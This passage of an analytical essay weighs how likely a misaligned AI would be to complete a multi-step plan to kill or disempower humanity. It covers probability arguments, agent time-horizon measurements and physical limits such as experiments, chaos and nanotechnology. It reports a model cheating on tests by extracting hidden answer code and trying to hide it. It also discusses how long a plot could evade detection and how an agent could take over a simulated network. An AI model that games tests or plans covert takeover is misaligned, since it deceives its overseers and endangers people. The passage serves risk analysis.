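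Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered point by point. He had made each guess conditional on every earlier step going right, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would prove too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would have cheap and powerful computers. He had ignored alternative routes because he thought they were negligible, and he put physical revival without a simulation below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version had too many vague "other" categories, which together came to a 75% chance of failure, and he had cut them down in a second version. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since before calculating the probability he had set a threshold above which he would sign up for cryonics, and had hoped to reach it.

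Kaufman conceded that it is hard to properly imagine being in a world where many unlikely things have already happened. One reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why, using Kaufman's own figures, which gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later steps more likely. Someone making 30 guesses can't look for such explanations behind each one.

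Even so, Kaufman thought the method was good. Businesses use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, by multiplying together the shares who continue from each page to the next, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. The same discussion includes a report that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting competition, used the method all the time.

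The business example supports the sceptic's argument less than it appears to. A shop can measure the conditional probability that a customer who reaches the payment page will pay, because it can count the customers who got that far and how many of them paid. Nobody has such counts for the steps of a plan to kill everyone, so every probability in the calculation is a guess about a situation nobody has observed.

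Some people have concluded from the name "multiple stage fallacy" that it is always a mistake to multiply the chances of stages. Others call this belief the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The chain rule is a theorem, and it gives the right answer whenever the conditional chances are right and all the stages are necessary, so pointing out that an argument has many stages does not refute it.

The many-steps argument doesn't obviously commit the fallacy either. The fourteen steps came from someone who believed the plan could work, so no motivated sceptic had padded the list. Its weakness is that the sceptic had no conditional probabilities for the steps, and "each part can go wrong" is true whether the chance of failure is 1% or 50%.

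### Steps of a plan and premises of an argument

The most recent dispute over the fallacy is about the case for catastrophe as a whole rather than an AI's plan. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and divided that case into five stages, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier stages have gone badly.

| What has to be true | Bentham's Bulldog's probability |
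|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods do not align them either | 30% |
| No near-miss leads people to shut them down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| All of these | 2.6% |

These are premises of an argument, not steps that the AI carries out. The formula for retries doesn't apply to them, because the AI can't fail at "people build superintelligent agents" and then try again. The entire fourteen-step plan belongs inside the last premise.

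The 4% from fourteen steps at 80% can't replace the blogger's 80% in the last row, because the 4% is for one plan, tried once, with no second chances, while the last row covers every plan an AI might ever try, at any speed, and includes disempowerment as well as death. Swapping them would wrongly cut the total from 2.6% to 0.1%, which happens to match the sceptic's 2022 figure.

The writer of an argument also chooses how many premises it has. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses only two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate uses six. A reader who was 80% sure of every premise would get 64% with two premises, 33% with five and 26% with six, although the danger would be the same in all three cases. An argument with few premises may also prove less than it seems to. *Is the argument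 that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong post about a philosophy paper, reconstructs the case from two premises, but they establish only that a superintelligence is possible and *might* have a goal at odds with human existence.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to the review. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he was conditioning each stage on the ones before. Harms did not think that saying so was enough. He objected especially to the blogger's policy of taking "the outside view on each step", which in practice means choosing a moderately uncertain figure for every stage because the stage is controversial. To illustrate the problem, he supposed that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds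 reasonable, but using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

Harms also named routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. A person might use an obedient AI to kill, a single rogue AI might succeed even if most AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose control without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had given human misuse a separate 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment. Adding these routes would raise the total risk, but only the rogue AI route would support the claim that a misaligned AGI kills everyone quickly.

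### Whether survival is the narrow target

The error in Harms's hundred years is the opposite of Silver's. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster, while in a *conjunctive* model they must all hold together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith as an example of the conjunctive kind and Soares as an example of the disjunctive kind. It adds that both kinds simplify, since a real disaster might need either A and B together or C alone.

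A disjunctive argument can mislead by slightly overstating many small chances. If there are 20 independent routes to disaster and each has a 1% chance, the total chance of disaster is about 18%. If someone instead gives each route a 5% chance, which sounds just as modest, the total is about 64%. People seldom calculate the total. They say the case for doom is disjunctive and leave the reader to imagine a large number.

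Critch and Tsimerman (2025) give the purest statement of the disjunctive view in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends this outcome: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. To survive, humanity must avoid all five. They acknowledge that this is a tautology. It would be just as true if each route had a one-in-a-million chance.

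Soares (2022) goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, arguing that survival is the narrow target, in reply to people who kept telling him that catastrophe sounded like one. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and lists about fifteen things that have to go right for us to survive. On his list, at least one leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI safely and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers must foresee every lethal problem, its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and the technology must not leak.

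This applies the many-steps argument to humanity's survival instead of the AI's success. If each of fifteen conditions has an 80% chance of being met, humanity has a 3.5% chance of surviving, just as the AI with fourteen steps has a 4% chance of succeeding. The same arithmetic makes doom nearly impossible for one writer and nearly certain for the other, because the first divides the AI's success into steps and the second divides humanity's survival into conditions.

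Soares anticipated the objection. He agreed that his conditions are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, and that success at some would make others unnecessary. He also accepted that adding more conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. As in the example of the two AIs, if humanity is equally likely to be competent, with a 99% chance at each condition, or incompetent, with a 50% chance, it survives about 43% of the time. Soares's figure is much lower because he is fairly sure that humanity is incompetent. His main evidence is the American government's handling of Covid-19, including a ban on private testing, but one government's bad performance can't support 90% on its own.

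However, correlation doesn't always help humanity. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one disaster may make another more likely. Restricting the best AI to governments and trusted companies would keep it from some dangerous people, but it would also concentrate power. When meeting one condition for survival makes another less likely to be met, multiplying their separate chances would make survival look more likely than it is.

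Bensinger endorses Soares's view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* and quotes a listener's account of a long interview with Yudkowsky. According to the listener, the interviewer thought several things would all have to go wrong for humanity to end, so preventing any one of them would save us, whereas Yudkowsky thought several things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Each therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and had to provide the evidence. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a philosophical commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, finds a similar reversal in their work. They start from humanity's destruction and look for ways to escape it, whereas debates about AI usually assume survival and look for ways it could end.

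Yudkowsky defends his starting point by comparing the future to a lottery. You don't have an even chance of winning a lottery just because you will either win or lose, and he thinks that most possible futures, like most tickets, are losers for us. Aryeh Englander, in an exchange that Bensinger reproduces, answered that being unsure which model of the future is right should lower the estimate of doom. He seems right. Suppose you are 80% sure of a model in which humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and give the other 20% to a model in which the chance is 80%. Your overall chance of survival is about 17%, most of it from the model you think is probably wrong. Yudkowsky replied that a flawed flying machine won't stay up just because more optimists offer theories about why it should. That is a good reason to ignore bad theories, but it doesn't show that all the optimistic theories are bad.

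Bensinger does not consider the disjunctive argument decisive. He notes that many things have to go right in a rocket launch, yet NASA's launches usually succeed. They succeed because engineers work on every step until it is reliable, and because they have learned from rockets that blew up. A plan with many steps is much less likely to fail when somebody capable is working to make each step succeed than when it depends on luck. This is encouraging about human survival if people work on AI safety as NASA works on rockets. But it also makes the fourteen steps less reassuring, because a capable AI would be working to complete them.

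Soares's list also leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat us, an omission that concerned one commenter, titotal. If such an AI could fail, humanity has another way to survive, even if no one has solved alignment. With the numbers used above, this raises the chance of survival a great deal if people notice most failures, and much less if they notice one in ten. Bensinger answered titotal with reasons to think that AI will reason far better than people do. He noted that humans can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second and, like Yudkowsky, pointed to Go. His answer doesn't address how often the physical steps of a plan would go wrong, or who would be watching when they did.

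## How well AI agents carry out long chains of steps today

The last section used invented probabilities for each step, but researchers have measured how reliably today's AI agents finish long tasks. An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take a series of actions without a person directing each one. In 2023, the best agents failed about half the time at software tasks that take a programmer four minutes. By the spring of 2026, the task length at which they failed about half the time had risen to at least 16 hours, or two working days.

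### How METR measures a time horizon

These figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. METR fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

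According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. The two measures are often confused. A two-hour task is one that a newly hired professional could do in two hours, though somebody who already knew the project would need less.

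*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because newer agents are more reliable and recover better from mistakes. The doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some later results: 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

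In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. When it published the estimate, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026), only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so there were few tasks left that the best agents could fail. Even for Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

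The next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was even harder to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) tested it in June and caught it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is scored, and METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

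The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one professional typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The 16-hour horizon could then really be 7 or 37 hours.

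### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, noticed that a very simple rule roughly explains METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. A long task is then like a chain of many small steps, each with the same chance of going wrong, and one failure ruins the whole. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

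chance of success = 0.5^(t / T)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. By the same rule, it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. This calculation is the many-steps argument with a measured failure rate, which the sceptic did not have in 2022.

The next table compares the rule with results at both levels of success. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) collected the figures for GPT-5 and for o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*. The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the last uses its larger successor.

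| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk is constant | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

In every row, the agent does worse on short tasks than the rule predicts. The fit is worst for Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted length. Mythos Preview seems to fit fairly well, but its 50% horizon of 16 hours is only a lower limit. If the true figure were 30 hours, the rule would predict almost ten hours at 80% instead of four.

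Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had tried a formula with one more number in it, *k*:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original rule. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the humans who did the same tasks.

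This makes a large difference to long plans. If a job is ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, such as four weeks of skilled work for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the agent would finish it 0.1% of the time under a constant risk and about 6% of the time with *k* at 0.6. A person with the same horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would finish it about 20% of the time. Assuming a constant risk therefore makes a long plan look much less likely to work than it is, although 6% is still a poor chance.

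The risk probably falls because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. An agent that has completed most of a task has shown that it is good at that kind of task, much as the AI that passed the first few steps in the last section was probably the brilliant one. METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third. If each attempt had a separate 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six attempts at only about one task in 64.

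Retrying doesn't help an agent with tasks it always fails, but if it knew which tasks it always completes, it could try to build its plan from those.

The long chains in the last section had good odds only when each step was about 99% reliable, and measurements are weakest at that level of reliability. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes if the risk of failure is constant, and about 50 seconds under Hamilton's formula with *k* at 0.6. Ord points out that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

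METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability. If they double every four months, an agent that is 99% reliable at 14-minute tasks now would be equally reliable at 16-hour tasks in about two years. If it is that reliable only at 50-second tasks now, it would take almost three and a half years. Either way, a failure rate measured in 2026 would soon be out of date.

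### A simulated attack with 32 steps

METR's tasks vary in their number of steps, which nobody counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a test closer to the chains in the many-steps argument, a simulated company network in which an agent has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

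In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It got through 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, based on the systems that run industrial machinery, which the earlier version had failed.

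If every step is equally hard, the reliability of a single step is the 32nd root of the success rate:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

An improvement of two percentage points per step was therefore enough to double the number of completed attacks. Some of the doubling may have been luck, since ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

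The steps also varied in difficulty. If each had a 96.3% chance of success, the average attempt would have ended after about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. It seems to have completed much of the chain easily and then got stuck at particular places. An average reliability per step doesn't show where those places are, which a defender would want to know.

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents lost nothing by setting off alarms, so they could try again after a failure. In the retry formula, the chance that anyone notices a failed attempt was zero. An agent with any chance of completing a step would eventually complete it if it had unlimited attempts. The agents failed because some steps were beyond them or because they ran out of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each attempt was limited to 100 million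 tokens, and the best model was still improving when it reached that limit.

The 96% and 98% are therefore chances of eventually completing a step when nobody is watching. The chance of succeeding at the first attempt must be lower, though AISI does not give it. Suppose it were 80%. The agent would then complete all 32 steps about 45% of the time if defenders noticed one failure in ten and stopped the attack, and about 2% of the time if they noticed half. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring and defenders to later simulations.

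These percentages are a poor guide to the fourteen-step plan, because its steps are not similar in size and difficulty to those in AISI's simulation. The plan would succeed 80% of the time if each step had a 98.4% chance of success, but a step in the simulation takes a human less than 40 minutes on average, while one step in the plan is "produce the weapon".

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks and AISI's simulation both have a clear goal, and a computer can check whether the agent has reached it. Agents are less reliable at ordinary work, where goals are less clear and success is harder to check. Two AI companies have published figures on this.

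OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are also evidence against a constant risk of failure. If the risk were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, rather than 35%. The longer tasks may also have been of a different kind, though. In October, success rates for different types of work ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

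The gap between tests and real work is much wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview reached 80% on four-hour tasks. Part of the gap comes from how the two kinds of task are timed, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the right field might be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because the length of real OpenAI tasks that agents complete with 80% reliability has increased more slowly since June than METR's trend would predict.

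METR has been looking for harder tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, including one on conceptual reasoning. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but agents remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

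This weakness probably comes from how developers train agents. They use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards agents when they succeed and works best when a computer can check success at once. No program could check much of a plan to kill everyone, such as whether a supplier had become suspicious or whether a deceived employee would keep quiet. Today's agents would probably carry out such a plan less reliably than their horizons suggest, which supports the sceptic's case. That support is weaker for later systems, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

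### Physical steps and secrecy

All of these tests take place on computers, where an agent can restore a file, start a fresh copy of a program and see within seconds whether its second attempt worked. An agent has fewer chances to retry physical steps. A failed attempt in a laboratory may waste weeks and use up materials that somebody has to reorder, and nobody can take back a weapon after releasing it.

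A few steps of this kind can decide the fate of a whole plan. Suppose that ten of the fourteen steps are digital and that retries bring each of them to 99%. The other four are physical, and the AI gets one attempt at each, with an 80% chance of success:

0.99^10 × 0.8^4 ≈ 37%

If the digital steps became perfect, the total would rise only to 41%. If the physical steps also reached 99%, it would rise to 87%. Progress in software is therefore weaker evidence about such a plan than it seems, unless better software also makes the physical steps more reliable. METR found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that horizons are growing exponentially in other fields too, including self-driving cars, but their lengths vary a great deal between fields, so we can't infer the horizon for running a factory from a 16-hour horizon in software.

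The fourteen-step plan would also have to stay secret, and no test measures whether an agent can manage that over a long period. METR records whether an agent finished its task, and AISI's simulation had nobody to hide from. GPT-5.6 Sol did try to hide its cheating, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI's monitoring caught it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also discovered. These cases don't show how often agents go undetected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, but warned that if later models seemed to behave much better, they might have learned to avoid detection.

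An agent that hid well for a day would give little evidence that it could hide for six months. If people have a 1% chance of discovering a plot on any given day, the plot has an 87% chance of surviving two weeks but only a 16% chance of surviving six months. If the daily chance is 0.1%, it has an 84% chance of surviving six months. To show with 95% confidence that the daily chance is no higher than 0.1%, researchers would have to watch for about 3,000 days without a single discovery. Running many copies of the agent at once would save time, but copies in the same surroundings would tend to make the same mistakes. The people running the test would also know there was something to find, whereas the people an AI had to fool might not be looking.

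## Where more intelligence helps and where it does not

Today's agents are not superintelligent, and people who expect a misaligned AGI to kill everyone quickly think a superintelligence would get around obstacles that stop a lesser system. Critics have named four obstacles that might stop a superintelligence too. Some facts can be learned only from experiments, which take time. Some events are too chaotic to predict. Some calculations may be too large for any computer. And a clever player can still lose to an opponent who starts with far more resources. All four limits are real, but how much they would slow an AI down depends on what it is trying to do.

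### Waiting for experiments

A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a chemist testing a new molecule usually has to order materials, prepare a sample and wait.

Faster thinking does not shorten the wait. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the speed of a superintelligence's thought at 10,000 times ours or more, even on existing computers. Suppose that a project would take people ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two spent waiting for results. The superintelligence would do the thinking in about seven hours, but it would still have to wait:

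8 years / 10,000 + 2 years ≈ 2 years and 7 hours

The AGI would have to cut the waiting by a factor of 26 to finish in four weeks. It might do this by choosing its experiments better. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do 190 years' worth of human thinking during a week's wait, so it should waste very few experiments.

However, choosing experiments well only helps up to a point. Suppose that only one of a million possible designs works, and that each experiment gives a yes-or-no result. At best, each result rules out half of the remaining designs, so it takes about 20 experiments to find the right one. If each takes a week and depends on the one before, that is 20 weeks. If existing data had already narrowed the designs to a thousand, it would take ten weeks. With a thousand laboratory benches, the AI could test all thousand designs at once and finish in a week, but that many benches would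 be hard to hide.

The history of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine supports both sides. *Contra EY* says that Moderna made its first batch 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but that 36 years passed between the first synthetic mRNA vaccines and the first mass-produced one. The 45 days are the better guide if an AI only has to recombine what people already know, and the 36 years if it has to create a new field. Even then, 36 years is probably too long an estimate. One reader objected that some of the post's slow inventions, such as the submarine, went through long periods when nobody was under much pressure to improve them, and that an AGI would start with all of modern science, whereas one that appeared in 1760 would have to discover most of it.

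Another reader agreed that an AGI would need a lot of trial and error but was unsure that the process would be as slow as ours. With human cooperation, an AGI could probably do research much faster than we do, but a need for secrecy might slow it down a lot. A third reader, one of the most worried in the thread, doubted that we would have more than a year to live after the release of an AGI that could plan as well as most accountants. A year is much shorter than the thirty years *Contra EY* predicts, but still longer than a few weeks.

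### From a design to something that works

A recent result gives some idea of how often a design becomes a working product. Stanford researchers started with about 300 designs from an AI model and announced 16 new viruses, a success rate of roughly 5%. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the designs were modelled on natural ones. Designs for a machine unlike anything in nature would probably succeed less often, although a better designer would raise the rate.

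With a success rate of 5%, a designer who could make only one attempt would usually fail. But one who could test 55 designs at once would have a good chance that at least one worked, provided that they did not all share the same fault:

1 − (1 − 16/300)^55 ≈ 95%

The number of attempts matters even more when a machine has several new parts. If it has three, each with the same 5% chance of working, the chance that all three work at the first attempt is about 1 in 6,600. If the designer tests 55 versions of each part separately, 165 tests in total, the chance of finding a working version of all three is 86%. The parts might still fail when put together, which would mean another round of testing.

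The other result comes from a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some of them with access to AI models. Of those with access, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five, too few to show that AI made any difference or to rule out a modest benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better teachers. Still, an AI that cannot do laboratory work itself needs skilled people to do it, and in this trial AI help did not clearly give novices the skill they needed. A misaligned AI could look for experts instead, but experts are more likely to notice what they are making.

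### Errors that grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works through an example with a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces between three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two discs is at least 5 cm. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge of a disc at a slightly different angle and leaves in a slightly different direction. The error then widens as the ball crosses the gap. Each bounce multiplies it by at least

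2L / R = (2 × 5) / 2 = 5

Suppose that we know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the error is

10^−10 m × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 m, or 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disc, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Measuring the position more precisely would not help, because quantum physics would then make the ball's speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

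The next table shows how little each improvement in measurement achieves.

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | about 2 |
| 0.001 mm | about 6 |
| The width of an atom (0.0000001 mm) | about 12 |

From top to bottom, the measurement becomes ten million times more precise, and the forecast gets ten bounces longer. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as a larger example. Forecasts for the first few days have steadily improved, but after about ten days a simulation is less accurate than the average weather for that time of year.

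Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where it rolls predictably, so it spends little time among the discs. Critics of the chaos argument think an AI would do the same with its plans. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader expected a good planner to avoid plans that rely on predicting unpredictable things. A reader of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* added that the more you can control what happens, the less you need a long forecast.

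*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can force it to stand upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would apply to humans too, who achieve a great deal even though chaos limits their planning.

These replies are right that chaos doesn't make takeover impossible, but control requires some power over the system. The pinball player can catch the ball because she has flippers, and an AI hiding on other people's computers would have few comparable means of control. Chaos may also reduce the AI's advantage over us. AI Impacts points out that if humans, perhaps with narrow AI tools, are already close to the best possible performance at many skills, a superintelligence can't be far ahead of us at those skills. Its lead in ten-day weather forecasting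 would be small, but nobody knows how many of the skills that matter in a conflict are like weather forecasting.

The most important case may be the human brain. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and think some important human behaviour is probably impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to control a particular person precisely over a long period. It would have less trouble if any person would do. A fraudster who sends a million emails can't predict who will reply, but he knows from experience roughly how many people will. Chaotic systems, similarly, often have stable averages even though their details are unpredictable. However, some of the people who don't fall for the fraud will report it.

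### Calculations that are too large

An AI could avoid much of the waiting if it could simulate its experiments. The equations of quantum physics describe how atoms bind together, but nobody can solve them exactly for anything as large as a protein, so chemists use approximations. With one common method, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise the idea of molecular machines, designed a gear of about 3,500 atoms. A ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, has more than 100,000. If the calculation for the gear took a day, the same calculation for the ribosome would take much longer on the same computer:

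(100,000 / 3,500)^3 ≈ 23,300 days ≈ 64 years

That would cover a single arrangement of the atoms, and a machine has to move.

*Contra EY* argues more generally that an AGI could replace experiments with simulation only if it had a fast way to solve *NP-hard* problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But a problem can be NP-hard even if many cases of it can be solved quickly, because the term means only that nobody has a fast method for *every* case. A designer needs to solve only the cases in its own design, and it can choose them. One reader suggested that an AGI would avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and build its machine from a larger number of simple ones. Human engineers similarly build bridges from standard beams whose strength they already know.

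A problem can also turn out to need less computation than it seems to. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins with ordinary computing power. It learned from structures that experimenters had already measured, so it did not have to simulate every atom. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins, but later versions can predict many such groups.

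AlphaFold's success depended on data from decades of laboratory work, and an AI trying to do the same for an entirely new kind of machine would have no such data. The sceptic in *Convince me that humanity isn’t doomed by AGI* made this point, suggesting that simulations of tiny machines might remain imprecise without a great deal of experimental data. Running a simulation also can't confirm that it is accurate in conditions nobody has measured. Better computing can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but probably not to zero for anything very new.

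### Molecular machines

*Molecular nanotechnology* is the idea of building machines out of individual atoms and molecules, including machines that copy themselves. It is the best test of these limits because Yudkowsky's scenario depends on it and people have tried it.

In the passage that *Contra EY* quotes, an AI orders proteins from companies over the internet and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Suppose this route has three stages, and one round of ordering, mixing and checking takes a week. The route takes three weeks if every stage works the first time, but thirty if each needs ten rounds.

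Experience with real atoms suggests that first attempts usually fail. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to develop *mechanosynthesis*, which means using a tool to push atoms or molecules into place instead of letting them meet at random in a liquid. Its members, nearly all of whom worked on theory, hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In one of their simulations, a tool failed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface in four out of five attempts. In a later simulation, the tool worked every time.

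Nobody could tell which simulation was right, because the experiments never got far enough to test them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. After ten months the team had a few blurred images of a diamond surface and gave up on diamond. The microscope's fine tip kept losing its shape, and each time the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. The theorists had calculated how atoms would bind to the tool but had not foreseen this problem. The team then turned to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch. In 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

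A computational physicist who reviewed the field that year guessed that this kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it ever came. Past forecasts had been much too optimistic; in 1999, Yudkowsky himself expected the technology by 2010.

This history is weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about human researchers. The project was small and short of money, and Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a hard test, so a failure with diamond doesn't rule out other materials. But the history shows the kind of problem people discover only by trying something.

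The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build any protein they have instructions for. Self-copying molecular machines therefore already exist. Evolution, unlike an engineer who can plan ahead, needs almost every step towards a new design to be useful in itself, so it has probably missed many good designs. Freely rotating wheels, for example, seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules.

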